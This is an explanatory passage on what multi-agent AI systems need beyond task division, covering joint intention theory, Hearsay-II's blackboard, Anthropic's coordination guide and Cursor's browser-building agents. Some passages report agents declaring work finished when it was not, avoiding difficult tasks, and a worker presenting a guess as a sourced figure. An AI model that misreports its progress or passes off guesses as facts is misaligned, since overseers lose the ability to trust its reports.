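# What collaboration between AI agents requires beyond dividing the task

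## Dividing work and working together

A multi-agent system is a computer system in which several AI agents work on one job. Developers build such systems for work that is too long or too broad for a single agent, such as writing a large program or searching thousands of documents. The usual method is task decomposition, in which a person or an agent splits the job into parts and hands each part to a different agent. Even if every agent does its own part well, the combined result can be wrong. Two parts may contradict each other, or two agents may have done the same work without knowing it. Computer scientists were asking what agents need beyond a good division of the task decades before language models could do such work, when they studied networks of computers and teams of simulated pilots.

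An agent, as the term is now used, is a language model that acts in a loop. The model receives text and chooses a next step, such as opening a file, running a search or starting a program. Ordinary software carries out the step and adds the result to the text. This repeats until the task is done. The agent's tools are the things it can call on, such as the search. Its *context* is all the text it has when it chooses a step: instructions, messages, files it has read and tool results. Only this context and what the model learned in training affect the choice. Two agents that run on the same model therefore share its training, but neither can access what the other has found since the job began.

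The *harness* is the software around the models. It builds each agent's context, runs the tool calls and controls which ones take effect, so it can stop an agent from overwriting a file regardless of the model's output. It also carries messages between agents. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of coding agents with a simple harness that passes messages through a database and adds each one to the prompt for the receiving agent's next step. A message comes too late if the receiver has already taken the step it concerns.

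Many systems have one *lead* and several *workers*. The lead plans, hands out tasks and combines results, and each worker does one assigned part in its own context. The worker returns its result in a *handoff*, a report that is usually much shorter than the material behind it. A worker may read two hundred pages and return ten lines. If the worker leaves out its doubts, the lead can learn of them only by asking or by reading the pages itself.

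### Sharing tasks and sharing results

In *Frameworks for Cooperation in Distributed Problem Solving* (1981), Reid Smith and Randall Davis drew the basic distinction between task-sharing and result-sharing in networks of computers that work on a common problem. In task-sharing, machines spread the load by handing subtasks to one another, which suits problems whose parts are nearly independent. The main difficulty is matching tasks with machines, and Smith and Davis described a form of bidding for this, in which a machine announces a task and others offer to take it. In result-sharing, machines exchange partial results. This suits problems in which no machine can settle its own part without some of the others' findings. Each works on the problem from a somewhat different side, and a finding by one makes some of another's candidate answers more likely and rules out others. The speech recogniser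 Hearsay-II worked this way, with modules that posted their guesses on a shared "blackboard".

Roschelle and Teasley (1995) drew a similar distinction for people in *The Construction of Shared Knowledge in Collaborative Problem Solving*, a study of students who worked together at a computer simulation of moving objects. They used "cooperation" to mean dividing the labour so that each person is responsible for part of the problem, and "collaboration" to mean a continued effort to build and maintain a shared conception of the problem. Collaboration in this sense requires more than result-sharing, because two agents can exchange figures and still mean different things by "revenue".

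Writers on AI agents do not all follow this usage. Khatua and colleagues define "collaboration" as any work by two or more parties towards a shared goal, and keep "cooperation" for the more demanding case in which one party may also help with things outside its own responsibility. This nearly reverses Roschelle and Teasley's terms. For long tasks, the useful sense of collaboration is the narrower one, in which agents adjust to one another's findings, plans and changes as they work.

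Many jobs need no collaboration in this sense. If fifty agents each search one document for a certain phrase, decomposition is enough, because no agent needs another's result, no agent changes anything that another reads, and the fifty answers do not have to agree. Decomposition alone is not enough if the fifty agents each translate one chapter of a manual. They meet the first two conditions but not the third, because the same valve must have the same name in every chapter. A glossary written in advance would fix this if its author had foreseen every term.

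Long tasks tend to break these conditions even when they hold at the start. Whoever divides the job has to guess how the parts will depend on one another, because no one has done the work yet. The agents then run into things the plan did not allow for, such as a program that needs a change in a file two agents are using, or a source that proves to be out of date after an agent has relied on it. A larger team also has more places where parts can depend on one another, since three agents form three pairs, ten form 45 and a hundred form 4,950. Some developers conclude that a single agent should do such work. Those who divide it anyway need some account of what the agents owe one another.

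### Joint intention

The most exact account of this kind comes from work in logic and philosophy around 1990. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) begins by comparing ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic act at the same time, and signs and rules coordinate them, but nobody would call them a team, as we would drivers who decide to travel somewhere as a convoy. The paper tries to explain what the convoy has that ordinary traffic lacks.

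*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) shows that a convoy requires more than each driver intending to do his or her part and all of them knowing this. Suppose driver A is leading driver B, who is to follow until B recognises the way home, and A realises that A does not know where B lives. A rational agent gives up a goal it believes to be impossible, so A drops the intention to lead, and nothing in the arrangement stops A from speeding off. Likewise, B may recognise the road and pull over to enjoy the view. The arrangement is fragile even if neither of these things happens, because each driver knows that they could. When A makes a turn, B may wrongly conclude that A has given up. When B stops with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way, and if B foresees this mistake, B may be afraid to stop at all.

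Levesque and colleagues build their repair from the case of one agent. An agent is committed to a goal *p* if it believes that *p* is not yet true, wants it to become true, and goes on wanting this until it believes either that *p* has come true or that *p* never will. The agent may also have a reason *q* for the goal, and may drop the goal if *q* no longer holds.

Treating the team as one large agent and replacing belief with mutual belief does not work either. (Two agents mutually believe something if both believe it, both believe that the other believes it, and so on without end.) The team would have to keep its goal until everyone mutually believed it to be impossible, but a member who privately finds out that *p* is impossible must drop the goal before the others know. Unlike a single agent, which knows when it has learned something, a team can be unaware of what one member has learned.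 Letting members quit as soon as mutual belief lapses would not help, since any moment of doubt about a partner would then dissolve the agreement.

The solution is a weaker attitude that each member can count on in the others. A member holds *p* as a *weak goal* if it is in one of these states:

- it does not believe that *p* is true yet, and wants it to become true;
- it believes that *p* is true, and wants everyone to believe this mutually;
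- it believes that *p* can never be true, and wants everyone to believe this mutually.

In *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language* (1996), Smith and Cohen described a further state, in which a member has learned that the reason *q* no longer holds and wants the others to know. A joint commitment then consists of three mutual beliefs: that *p* is not yet true, that all members want it, and that each will hold it at least as a weak goal. The last belief has to persist until the members mutually believe that *p* is achieved, impossible or pointless.

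The important consequence is a duty to inform. An agent that privately learns that the goal has been reached, cannot be reached or is no longer worth reaching may stop working towards it, but takes on a new commitment to tell the rest of the team, which lasts until they know. B may pull over on recognising the road, but has to signal first. The others can then keep working through moments of doubt, because a partner who knew the work was futile would tell them.

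A joint *intention* adds that the members do the action together while mutually believing throughout that they are doing it. Levesque and colleagues derive from this the small signals that people exchange during shared work, such as "ready" at the start and "uh-huh" along the way. They also point out that each member is committed to the whole action rather than to its own part in isolation, since lifting one end of a piano alone is useless. An agent that has done its part and sees a partner struggling will want to do its part again so that the whole action succeeds. A worker whose instructions mention only its own part has no reason to do this.

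Developers can apply these ideas without deciding whether language models have beliefs. Smith and Cohen present the formulas as a specification of how agents should behave, so the agents don't have to manipulate the formulas themselves, and a developer can read "believes" as "has in its context and acts on". A more serious problem is that Levesque and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that members can always eventually reach mutual belief and that an agent never changes its mind after judging a goal impossible. Real channels lose messages, so every confirmation would itself need confirming, and builders settle for less than mutual belief. Agents also sometimes give up on goals that turn out to be possible, and when they report the failure to the others, the whole team stops.

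### Teams of simulated pilots

The theory had an early practical trial in military simulation. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997) described companies of up to eight helicopters, each flown by a separate program, which had to fly to a battle position, scout it, attack and return. The first version had no general model of teamwork, only a coordination rule for each situation its builders expected, such as that a scout reports when it has finished scouting. These rules were enough for two or three automated pilots and few enemy vehicles. As the teams grew and human pilots specified more complex missions, the teams began to break down in ways nobody had planned for.

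Tambe lists some breakdowns from demonstrations and exercises in 1995 and 1996. A commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving the company at the battle position. One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle and told nobody, so the company planned a needless detour around it. Both clearly violated the duty to inform. In another run, the only scout crashed into a hillside while the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its message. A duty to inform could not help there because the scout no longer existed, so the others would have had to notice its absence. In another case, every helicopter had run out of ammunition, but the company failed to infer that its mission was over, which was a fact about the whole team rather than any one pilot.

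The builders first added a new rule after each failure, but further failures kept appearing as the missions grew. Tambe then replaced these special rules with STEAM, a general model of about 300 rules that are based on joint intentions and do not refer to helicopters. Agents in STEAM also watch whether teammates can still do their parts, and reassign a role when its holder has failed. STEAM also lets designers declare that one step depends on information from another. A scout that reports only "scouting finished" has met the duty to inform, but the others cannot choose good firing positions without knowing where the enemy is. When the designers have declared this dependency, the scout sends the enemy's coordinates along with the news that it has finished. The list of breakdowns does not include a failure rate, but it shows that a team needs more than rules about status.

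Sending messages also has downsides. Pynadath and Tambe, in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011), note that joint intention theory prescribes communication without any claim that the result is optimal. One earlier system had its agents announce that a goal had been achieved as soon as they believed it had, whereas STEAM weighs the downsides of sending a message against the risk of staying silent. For language models, each message takes up space in the receiver's context, leaving less room for the work itself.

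### Plans that fit together

The philosopher Michael Bratman approached the same subject through planning in *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992). Hoffman's *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (2003) summarises three features of such activity: the participants respond to one another, they are committed to the joint activity, and they are committed to supporting each other in it. Bratman also requires that the participants' subplans for carrying out their shared intention *mesh*, which means that it must be possible to carry out all of them together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* entry gives the example of two people who both intend that they paint the house together, while one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple. The participants must also intend their subplans to mesh, rather than rely on luck, so that they will adjust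 them if they stop meshing.

Philosophers disagree about whether a participant may leave a shared activity without the others' consent. Margaret Gilbert holds that nobody may withdraw from the activity or substantially change it unless the others agree, a condition that some find too strong. Levesque and colleagues allow an agent to stop on its own judgement as long as it tells the others. A developer must likewise decide whether a worker agent that finds its task impossible should report this and stop, or report it and wait for the lead agent to release it.

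### An invented example: the company report

In a hypothetical case, a bank wants a report on a company that makes pumps, and a lead agent assigns the company's finances, market and risks to three separate workers. The finance worker finds revenue of 46 million dollars in the annual filing. The market worker, who needs revenue to calculate the company's market share, finds 40 million in a different table of the same filing. Both copied their figures correctly. The company sold a division during the year that had brought in 6 million, and only the finance worker's table includes that revenue. The market worker divides 40 million by a market of 400 million and writes that the company holds 10 percent.

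The risk worker has to state how much the company depends on its largest customer. None of the worker's sources gives the figure. Similar companies often sell about a third of their output to one buyer, and the worker writes in its handoff, "The largest customer accounts for a third of revenue."

The lead joins the three parts and adds a summary saying that the company has revenue of 46 million, holds a tenth of its market and earns about 15 million from a single customer. The first two figures imply a market of 460 million, but a later page puts it at 400 million. The 15 million is a third of the revenue, and that third was only a guess. The report is wrong even though each worker delivered the part that the lead had assigned.

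The duty to inform covers only some of this. The risk worker had learned that it could not reach its goal with the sources it had, and it should have told the lead. But the two workers that read the filing had no failure to report, since each had found what it was looking for. They lacked a shared conception of the problem, in this case of what "revenue" should mean. The logic of joint intention also has no degrees of belief, so it cannot represent a report that something is probably true.

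The example points to four needs. The first is *shared state*, a record of the work that all agents can read and change. If the finance worker had entered its figure there, the market worker could have used it. The entry would need to include the definition and the page. Given only "46 million", the market worker would have calculated a share of 11.5 percent, which includes a division the company no longer owns.

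Agents also need to *report uncertainty*. A handoff should separate what the worker read from what it inferred or guessed, and give the source of each claim. With that information, the lead could have sent the risk worker back to look further, or told the bank that the figure was an estimate. Every agent that passes the work on has to keep these distinctions, because if the lead drops the word "estimated" from its summary, the reader can't tell that the figure is uncertain.

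Agents also need to *avoid duplicated work*. Two workers read the same long filing, and the bank paid for both readings. A list where agents mark the work they have taken on would have prevented this. But the second reading was also the only sign that the filing contained two revenue figures. If only one worker had read it, the report would have been consistent and the ambiguity would have stayed hidden. A second reading is worth paying for when someone orders it as a check and compares the results, which nobody did here.

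Lastly, agents need ways to find and settle conflicts. An agent can find a conflict only if it has both claims in its context at the same time. The lead had both handoffs, but the market worker's handoff gave the 10 percent share without the 40 million behind it, so the lead could see the contradiction only by redoing the calculation. To settle the conflict, someone has to go back to the source and then decide which definition the bank needs. The average of the two numbers, 43 million, is wrong under either definition, and a vote among agents that have not read the filing adds no information.

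Conflicts among agents come in three kinds, which call for different remedies. A conflict of *edits* arises when two agents change the same thing. If the finance and market workers both rewrite the opening paragraph, the later save may overwrite the earlier one. Software can catch this without understanding the text, because the changes fall on the same lines. It will miss contradictory edits to different lines, as when one worker changes a table to leave out the sold division and another goes on citing the old total. Conflicts of edits also occur in code. In an example from Khatua and colleagues, one agent changes how a program handles images when it saves data, while another adds a backup function to the same saving process. The two features are compatible, but agents that build them without coordinating can produce code that does not work together.

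Comparing lines cannot detect a conflict of *facts*, such as the one between 40 and 46 million. An agent has to recognise that two sentences, perhaps in different words and on different pages, are about the same quantity. Evidence can settle such a conflict, and sometimes shows that both statements are true once their definitions are stated.

Evidence may not be able to settle a conflict of *goals*. Suppose the lead has told the finance worker to keep the report to two pages and the risk worker to describe every risk in full. Both instructions are reasonable, and no filing will show which should give way. Resolving the conflict takes someone with authority over both workers, or a rule set beforehand. The agents need not want the same thing for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of rival parties that pass a law together from motives each finds unacceptable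 in the other. But the agents' plans must be able to succeed together, and here they cannot. This kind of conflict can look like a conflict of edits from outside. The risk worker adds a paragraph, the finance worker deletes it to save space, and the risk worker puts it back. Locking the file would only pause the exchange, because the workers' instructions would still conflict when the lock came off.

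## The shared blackboard of the Hearsay-II speech recogniser

A working design for shared state existed more than a decade before the logic of joint intention appeared. Between 1973 and 1976, a group at Carnegie-Mellon University built Hearsay-II, a program that took spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded it and several other speech programs in those years. In 1971, a study committee had set a common target for these programs, which was to understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and get the meaning wrong in fewer than one sentence in ten.

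*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) traces the difficulty of recognising speech to two sources of error. Speakers vary, pause and repeat themselves, often in noisy rooms, and the rules a program uses to interpret the sound are incomplete. A program may be unable to distinguish "till" from "tell" or "rings" from "brings", which leaves four readings of a three-word phrase. A grammar may rule some of them out, but it contains no information about the recording. Erman's group therefore wrote separate modules for the different kinds of knowledge and gave all of them one place to record their guesses.

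### Levels, ratings and links

The blackboard was a data structure that every module could read and change. Its levels ran from sound to meaning: measurements of the signal, short segments of sound, syllables, words, word sequences, phrases and, at the top, a query for the database. Each entry, called a *hypothesis*, was a possible reading of one stretch of the recording. For example, one hypothesis was that the words "and Feldman" occurred between 1.45 and 2.25 seconds into the recording, with a credibility rating of 90 on a scale from 0 to 100.

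Incompatible hypotheses about the same stretch of speech could stay on the blackboard until more evidence came in. Every hypothesis carried its start and end times, so the software could find competing hypotheses without interpreting the words. Links connected each hypothesis to the ones that supported it, such as a phrase to its words and those words to their syllables. If a module changed a hypothesis, the change carried through to everything built on it.

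The group called its modules *knowledge sources*. Each had a condition, which specified the kind of change on the blackboard that triggered it, and an action, which added or altered hypotheses. For example, a new syllable posted by the syllable module triggered the module that proposed words. Modules never called one another, and the person who wrote one did not need to know which others would use its results. This suited a project that produced about 40 modules in three years, each the work of one or two people.

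One change to the blackboard could trigger many modules, and running all of them would have overloaded the computer. All modules could use all findings, but a single program, the *scheduler*, decided which step to run next. It gave each waiting step a priority based on the hypotheses that had triggered the step, a short description of what it would probably add, and the general state of the blackboard. The scheduler ran the step with the highest priority and then recalculated the priorities.

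### One question from sound to sentence

Erman and colleagues follow a 2.25-second recording of the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" through the system. The first modules cut the sound into segments and proposed several possible types for each syllable. The word module looked these up in a pronunciation dictionary and posted 90 words. These included four of the six spoken words ("are", "by", "and" and "Feldman"), but not "any" or "Feigenbaum". The other 86 were wrong.

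Ratings of single words were unreliable, so another module looked for words that could be adjacent in the recording and that the grammar allowed next to each other. It posted four starting points: "are" at the beginning of the sentence (rated 97), "and Feldman" at the end (90), "eight" (85) and "Shaw and Marvin" (75). The first two were correct.

Other modules then tried to extend these fragments. The grammar allowed 292 words after an opening "are", and a comparison with the sound ruled out 277 of them. The best of the remaining 15 was "Reddy", a computer scientist's name, with a rating of 85, while "any" had 65. The blackboard now held "are Reddy", rated 91, and "are any", rated 86. A program that kept only the higher-rated phrase would have discarded "are any", which was correct.

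The scheduler turned to the other end of the sentence. Of 100 words that could come before "and Feldman", 24 remained after comparison with the sound, and "Feigenbaum" had the highest rating. Several words could come before "Feigenbaum", among them "by", "about" and "cite". The modules tried to extend the phrases starting with "about" and "cite" but found only weak candidates, such as "what" with a rating of 10. They had more success with "by Feigenbaum and Feldman", because the search from the beginning of the sentence had already put "any", one of the words that could precede it, on the blackboard. The module that added "any" to the phrase found that "are any" ended in the same word, and merged the two fragments into a complete sentence with a rating of 85.

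That was still below the rating of 91 for "are Reddy", so the program went on. A stopping module removed several dozen hypotheses that could no longer win, and the scheduler pursued the rest. "Are Reddy cited by" reached 80, but the only word that could follow it was "any", rated 30. When no promising step remained, the stopping module accepted the complete sentence, and a last module turned it into a database query. "Reddy" lost because nothing that matched the recording could follow it, although no single module had disproved it.

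### Accuracy, and a simpler rival

In the final test, one speaker read 23 new sentences from a 1,011-word vocabulary into a close-talking microphone in a noisy computer room, after 20 to 30 training sentences. Hearsay-II got the meaning wrong in 9 percent of the sentences and at least one word wrong in 19 percent. With so few sentences, each one changes the result by more than four percentage points. The program came close to the 1971 target, but that target called for many speakers.

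This result also depended on the modules that used the blackboard and the order in which they ran. In January 1976 the first complete set of modules, on the same framework, got more than 90 percent of sentences wrong with a vocabulary of only 250 words. The group replaced much of the set by September. In a separate experiment, the word-for-word error rate was 29 percent with the scheduler's priorities and 48 percent when every triggered module ran in turn. Running them in turn also took more than twice as long.

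Priorities helped only where the ratings were good enough. At first the group let the scheduler jump between any levels, so a promising syllable could lead straight to a word and then a phrase. This made results worse. Even at the word level, the correct word ranked between fourth and fifth on average among about 20 rivals for the same stretch of sound. The group then made the system finish each lower level before starting the next, and allowed selective search only from word sequences upwards.

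A second program from the same university, HARPY, beat Hearsay-II on the same tasks and test data. It misunderstood 5 percent of sentences and used about a third as much computation. HARPY's builders had compiled the grammar, the pronunciations and the rules for how words run together into a single network of 15,000 nodes, and the program searched this network for the path that best matched the sound. It had no modules exchanging guesses about words and phrases. Erman and colleagues say HARPY did better because it could keep weak partial answers for longer, it had better rules for the joins between words, and its builders had tuned it more thoroughly.

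They also accept that a flexible system may be unnecessary once someone has found a good specific method for a problem. HARPY's weakness was that any new kind of knowledge had to fit into the network, which took 13 hours to compile for this vocabulary. A shared record is most useful when nobody can predict how the pieces of knowledge will affect one another.

Even in Hearsay-II, much of the work stayed off the blackboard. Most modules kept private data in their own formats and posted only results that others could use. The group's attempts to move this internal work onto the blackboard either failed or made the program intolerably slow.

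### Several nodes and lost messages

A single blackboard requires every module to have fast access to the same memory. In 1976 Robert Kahn of DARPA suggested a setting without shared memory, in which cheap processors in different places would interpret sensor data together over slow radio links. According to Lesser and Corkill's history of their laboratory at the University of Massachusetts, this led to Distributed Hearsay-II. Victor Lesser, who had worked on the original program, wondered whether its methods for recovering from errors in speech could also compensate for information the nodes could not exchange. The nodes therefore exchanged only high-level hypotheses and kept the large amount of lower-level detail local.

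Lesser and Erman (1980), in *Distributed Interpretation*, tested the idea with the system spread over several nodes, and also with some messages lost. In such a design, a lost message takes away one of the receiver's reasons for preferring one interpretation over another, but other hypotheses may still supply the same reason. Tambe's helicopter company, by contrast, could not continue without one particular message from its scout.

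In 1981 Lesser and Corkill drew the general conclusion that agents with incomplete and even inconsistent views can reach a correct answer by exchanging tentative partial results. They called such systems *functionally accurate, cooperative*, meaning that the final answer has to be right but the results exchanged along the way do not. This requires less of a team than joint intention does, because the agents never have to reach mutual belief before they continue. In their history, Lesser and Corkill describe the aim as managing uncertainty rather than eliminating it, and accepting a good enough answer rather than searching for the best one.

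The approach worked in practice long before anyone could explain why. In *A First Step Toward the Formal Analysis of Solution Quality* (1994), Carver and Lesser noted that no one had formally analysed how good its answers were or what conditions it needed. One explanation from the laboratory is that, in many fields, an agent's best local answer is likely to be part of the correct overall solution once the agent's confidence in it passes a certain level. Agents can then exchange a few strong conclusions and leave out most of the evidence.

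This does not always hold. The two workers with different revenue figures for the pump company could each have rated their own figure highly, and exchanging those ratings would not have shown that their definitions differed.

Free exchange also did not settle which agent should work on what. In *A Retrospective View of FA/C Distributed Problem Solving* (1991), Lesser acknowledges that agents in such a system may act without coordination, and describes a series of increasingly elaborate control mechanisms meant to prevent this.

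### The design returns with language models

Language models have revived the idea of agents that work through a common record. Anthropic's guide *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes five ways to connect agents. In one, called *shared state*, agents read and write to a common database, file system or document without a coordinator. Someone first adds a question or a set of data. Each agent then looks for entries relevant to its work, acts on them and writes back what it finds.

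In Anthropic's example, four agents research the same question, one each through academic papers, industry reports, patents and news. The agent reading papers may find an important researcher whose company the industry agent should examine. In a system with a lead and workers, it would have to report this to the lead, which would need to recognise that the finding was relevant to another agent. Anthropic warns that details are often lost when passed on this way. With a shared store, the industry agent can read the finding as soon as it is there, and the work continues if any one agent stops.

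The guide compares shared state with *agent teams*, in which workers take assignments from a queue and work independently for long periods. Teams suit jobs whose parts do not interact, such as moving many separate services from one software framework to another. Shared state is better when agents need one another's findings while they work. For most uses, Anthropic recommends starting with a lead and workers, and changing the arrangement only after seeing where it works poorly. Developers can also use a lead for the whole job and a shared store for the part that needs close collaboration.

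Removing the coordinator creates problems of its own. Two agents may follow the same lead or pursue contradictory approaches. Anthropic considers endless reactions harder to deal with. Agent A writes a finding, agent B reads it and adds a follow-up, A responds to the follow-up, and the exchange continues without getting any closer to an answer. Locks and version numbers do not help, because every single write is legitimate. Anthropic proposes that developers build in a stopping rule from the beginning, and gives three options:

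- a limit on time;
- a halt after a set number of cycles without new findings;
- an agent whose job is to decide when the store contains a sufficient answer.

Hearsay-II had all of these in some form. Its stopping module ended the search when no promising hypothesis was left or when the program had used up its allotted time or memory. The scheduler gave further protection, since a new entry only added a step to the queue, and a low-priority step might never run.

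The rules are harder to apply to written notes. A time limit always works, but it can cut off an agent just before it finds the answer. The second rule needs a test for what counts as new, because two agents that rephrase each other's notes produce new text in every cycle without learning anything. A deciding agent needs clear criteria because, as Anthropic cautions elsewhere in the guide, an agent told only to check whether a result is good will approve whatever it receives.

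### A shared notebook for travel plans

Ou, Vaduguru and Fried (2025), in *Analyzing Information Sharing and Coordination in Multi-Agent Planning*, measured what a shared record adds. They used TravelPlanner, a test in which agents plan trips of three, five or seven days from a database of about four million entries. A plan passes only if it meets all of the traveller's demands, such as a budget, and every common-sense requirement.

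The team had four experts, for transport, hotels, restaurants and attractions, and separate agents that wrote and criticised the final plan. All the agents could read a shared conversation, but each expert's search results were private. Without a notebook, the planner had only what the experts had written about their results in the conversation. With the notebook, the software copied every search result into a record that the planner could read, so the experts did not have to decide what was worth passing on. Unlike experts sharing a blackboard, however, they could not read the notebook, so one expert's search results never guided another's search.

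Before the notebook was added, 17.5 percent of the plans contained at least one place, flight or other item that was not in the database. The notebook removed more than half of the flight-number errors and roughly tripled the share of the travellers' individual demands that the plans met, from 13 to 40 percent.

Ou and colleagues then added an orchestrator, an agent that read the conversation and chose which expert should act next. Each expert had only one turn when the order was fixed, but the orchestrator could return to an expert who had already acted. In one of their examples, the only restaurant with vegetarian food takes the trip over budget, so the transport expert has to find a cheaper flight. The table gives the share of plans that met every requirement.

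| System | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.25% | 7.5% |
| Team in fixed order, no notebook | 1.25% | not reported |
| Team in fixed order, with notebook | 5% | 15% |
| Team with notebook and orchestrator | 6.25% | 25% |

All these percentages are multiples of 1.25, which would fit a test of 80 trips. If so, the notebook raised the number of fully correct plans with GPT-4o from one to four, too few to establish the size of the effect. The results for individual demands and invented names are better evidence that the notebook helped. Both models are far behind those of late 2026, and a model that loses fewer details over a long conversation would gain less from a notebook.

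With Claude Sonnet 4, replacing the fixed order with the orchestrator added ten points, more than any other change in the table to a single part of the design. The orchestrator most often returned to the transport and hotel experts. In the analysis of these return visits, the failure rate for hotel requirements fell from 24.5 to 11 percent, while the rate for restaurant requirements, which the orchestrator rarely revisited, rose from 3.9 to 6.3 percent. The team failed to deliver any plan in 12.5 percent of cases, compared with 8.75 percent for the single agent, partly because some conversations reached the step limit. Although the planner can get correct prices from a record, an agent still has to notice that they exceed the budget and send an expert back to work.

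### What free text leaves out

Every Hearsay-II hypothesis had ratings and links, but neither of these modern designs requires them. Ou and colleagues' notebook holds search results without any measure of belief, and Anthropic describes a store of findings without calling for such a measure. This omission hardly matters for a flight number copied from a database, but it does for a guess like the risk worker's about the largest customer.

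Free text lets an agent record things that no designer provided for, such as a note that a revenue table includes a division the company has sold. But it has nothing like the start and end times that showed which hypotheses were rivals. Without links between entries, nobody can tell which ones depend on a figure that turns out to be wrong. The market worker's 10 percent share would stay in the store even after someone had corrected the revenue used to calculate it.

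Developers could require every entry to state its source, the entries it builds on and a degree of belief. The first two only require record-keeping. A degree of belief is easy to request but hard to make useful, as the Hearsay-II group found with its syllables and words. The builders of HWIM, another speech program in the DARPA project, calibrated each module's ratings against its past performance on test data. Developers could do the same with language models by checking how often the claims that an agent rates at 80 percent prove true. Without such a check, an 80 from one agent may not be comparable to an 80 from another, which would make any method of combining their reports unreliable.

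## Hundreds of coding agents building a web browser

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, also began with a record that every agent could read and change. After several redesigns, it settled on a system in which the agents writing the code never communicated with one another. Hundreds of them ran for about a week and wrote most of a web browser. Wilson Lin, the engineer who led the project, described it in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) and in more detail in *Towards self-driving codebases* (February 2026).

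A browser made a good test because it has many parts that must work together, and published standards specify what most of them should do. Lin first asked a single agent to write a plan, then kept telling it to continue. The agent wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of the whole and declared success far too early. Lin then had it work out which pieces depended on which, and started a separate agent by hand for each piece. These agents produced more code, but the results were hardly better because the agents could not communicate or report problems with the project as a whole.

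### Equal agents and one shared file

In the first design for a team, all agents had the same role. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its own entry. To prevent two agents from claiming the same task, an agent had to take a *lock* on the file, which stopped others from changing it until the agent released the lock.

Agents held locks for too long or forgot to release them. Some crashed while holding one, tried to take a lock they already had, or changed the file without a lock. More detailed instructions did not help. Even when locking worked, every agent had to queue for the same file, and twenty agents slowed to the output of one to three. The agents also rarely used a tool Lin's team gave them for waiting until another agent had finished something. They had to remember to take and release locks in the middle of other work, whereas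 in ordinary software a few fixed lines of code take a lock and release it a moment later.

The team next tried *optimistic concurrency control*, in which agents read freely and the software rejects a write if the file has changed since the agent read it. A crashed agent no longer blocked the rest, but the agents now avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and the project went for long periods without progress. No agent was responsible for making a whole feature work. Better access control could not fix this, because agents could follow the access rules and still claim only easy tasks.

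### From separate roles to one executor

Lin's team then separated the roles. A planner laid out the approach, and an executor was responsible for carrying it out and handed tasks to workers. When the executor had finished, a judge decided whether to run another round. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round lasted as long as its slowest worker. All the planning also came at the start of a round, so agents that ran into something unexpected could continue in the wrong direction until the next round.

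To remove the waiting, the team dropped the separate planner, and later the judge, so that the executor ran continuously and planned as it went along. To keep its information current, the team had it rewrite its notes instead of adding to them, and encouraged all agents to question earlier assumptions. The executor then started to pause at random, stop handing out work, write code itself and declare the job finished when it was not. It also failed to merge the workers' changes properly. Lin thinks the executor had too many duties, since it had to plan, research, assign tasks, check on workers, review and edit code, merge the results and judge when to stop.

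### The tree of planners

In the final design, a *root planner* is responsible for all of the user's instructions. It examines the project's current state and creates specific tasks, but it writes no code and does not know which agents pick up the tasks. When a planner finds that part of its work can be divided further, it starts a subplanner that takes full responsibility for that part and can divide it again. During an interview for Willison's *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), Lin showed one machine on which nine planners and 111 workers were building the part of the browser, FastRender, that handles the visual style of pages.

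A worker takes one task and makes its changes in its own copy of the repository, which holds the project's files and their history. It does not communicate with other workers or any planner while it works. When it finishes, it writes a single handoff, which the harness delivers to the planner that requested the task. The handoff covers what the worker did, any departures from the task, and its findings, concerns and suggestions.

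The planner receives the handoff as a new message, even if it had considered its part finished. It then fetches the latest code and can create more tasks. Subplanners report to the planners above them in the same way, so a discovery can reach an agent with a wider view. Suppose a worker writing the code that draws text finds that another part of the program measures letters wrongly. It cannot tell the agents working on that part, but it can describe the problem in its handoff. A planner responsible for both parts may eventually create a task to fix it, provided each planner on the way recognises that the problem is worth passing on.

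This gives every worker a duty to inform like the one in the theory of joint intention, but only towards its planner. The workers don't need mutual beliefs or a commitment to the whole project. Workers whose results contradict each other may have no concern to report, as with the two revenue figures in the pump company example.

Lin's January and February accounts differ on some points. In the January account, a judge still ended each cycle, the next cycle started afresh, and waking planners when their tasks finished was a future improvement. So parts of the tree described in February seem to be newer than the first published browser.

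### Removing the integrator and accepting errors

The tree originally included an *integrator*, an agent that checked the quality of all work and combined it, so that hundreds of workers would not have to merge their changes at once. But the integrator became a bottleneck because all work had to pass through it. The team changed its instructions, which did not fix the problem, and then removed it. Workers then merged their own changes, and Lin wrote in January that they were already capable of handling conflicts themselves.

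The team also stopped requiring every *commit*, a saved set of changes to the shared code, to be free of errors. Under that rule, one agent's typing mistake could stop everyone. Workers left their own tasks to repair it, and many tried to fix the same mistake at once and got in each other's way. The team then allowed small errors, expecting that another agent would soon fix them. Lin reports that the error rate stayed small and constant, without giving a figure, and suggests that an agent should regularly take a snapshot of the code and repair it before release.

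Lesser and Corkill's systems also tolerated errors along the way, but a wrong hypothesis on a blackboard cannot stop a whole program from running, as a single wrong line of code can. A worker that starts from a broken copy may also be unable to tell whether it caused a test to fail. Bad design decisions may cause no error message for a long time, so a steady rate of visible errors does not rule them out.

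Over the week, the agents made 10 million tool calls and wrote over a million lines of code in about 1,000 files. The system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. Willison reports that some 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak, about 300 to a machine, and that the repository held nearly 30,000 commits. Even if all of those commits were made that week, the average would be below 180 an hour.

### What the browser could do

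Two days after the January announcement, a developer writing under the name embedding-shapes tried to build the browser from the public code, but the build failed with 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) reports that embedding-shapes checked the last 100 commits and found none that compiled into a running program without errors. The project's automatic checks were also failing, and Cursor had published no instructions for building the browser.

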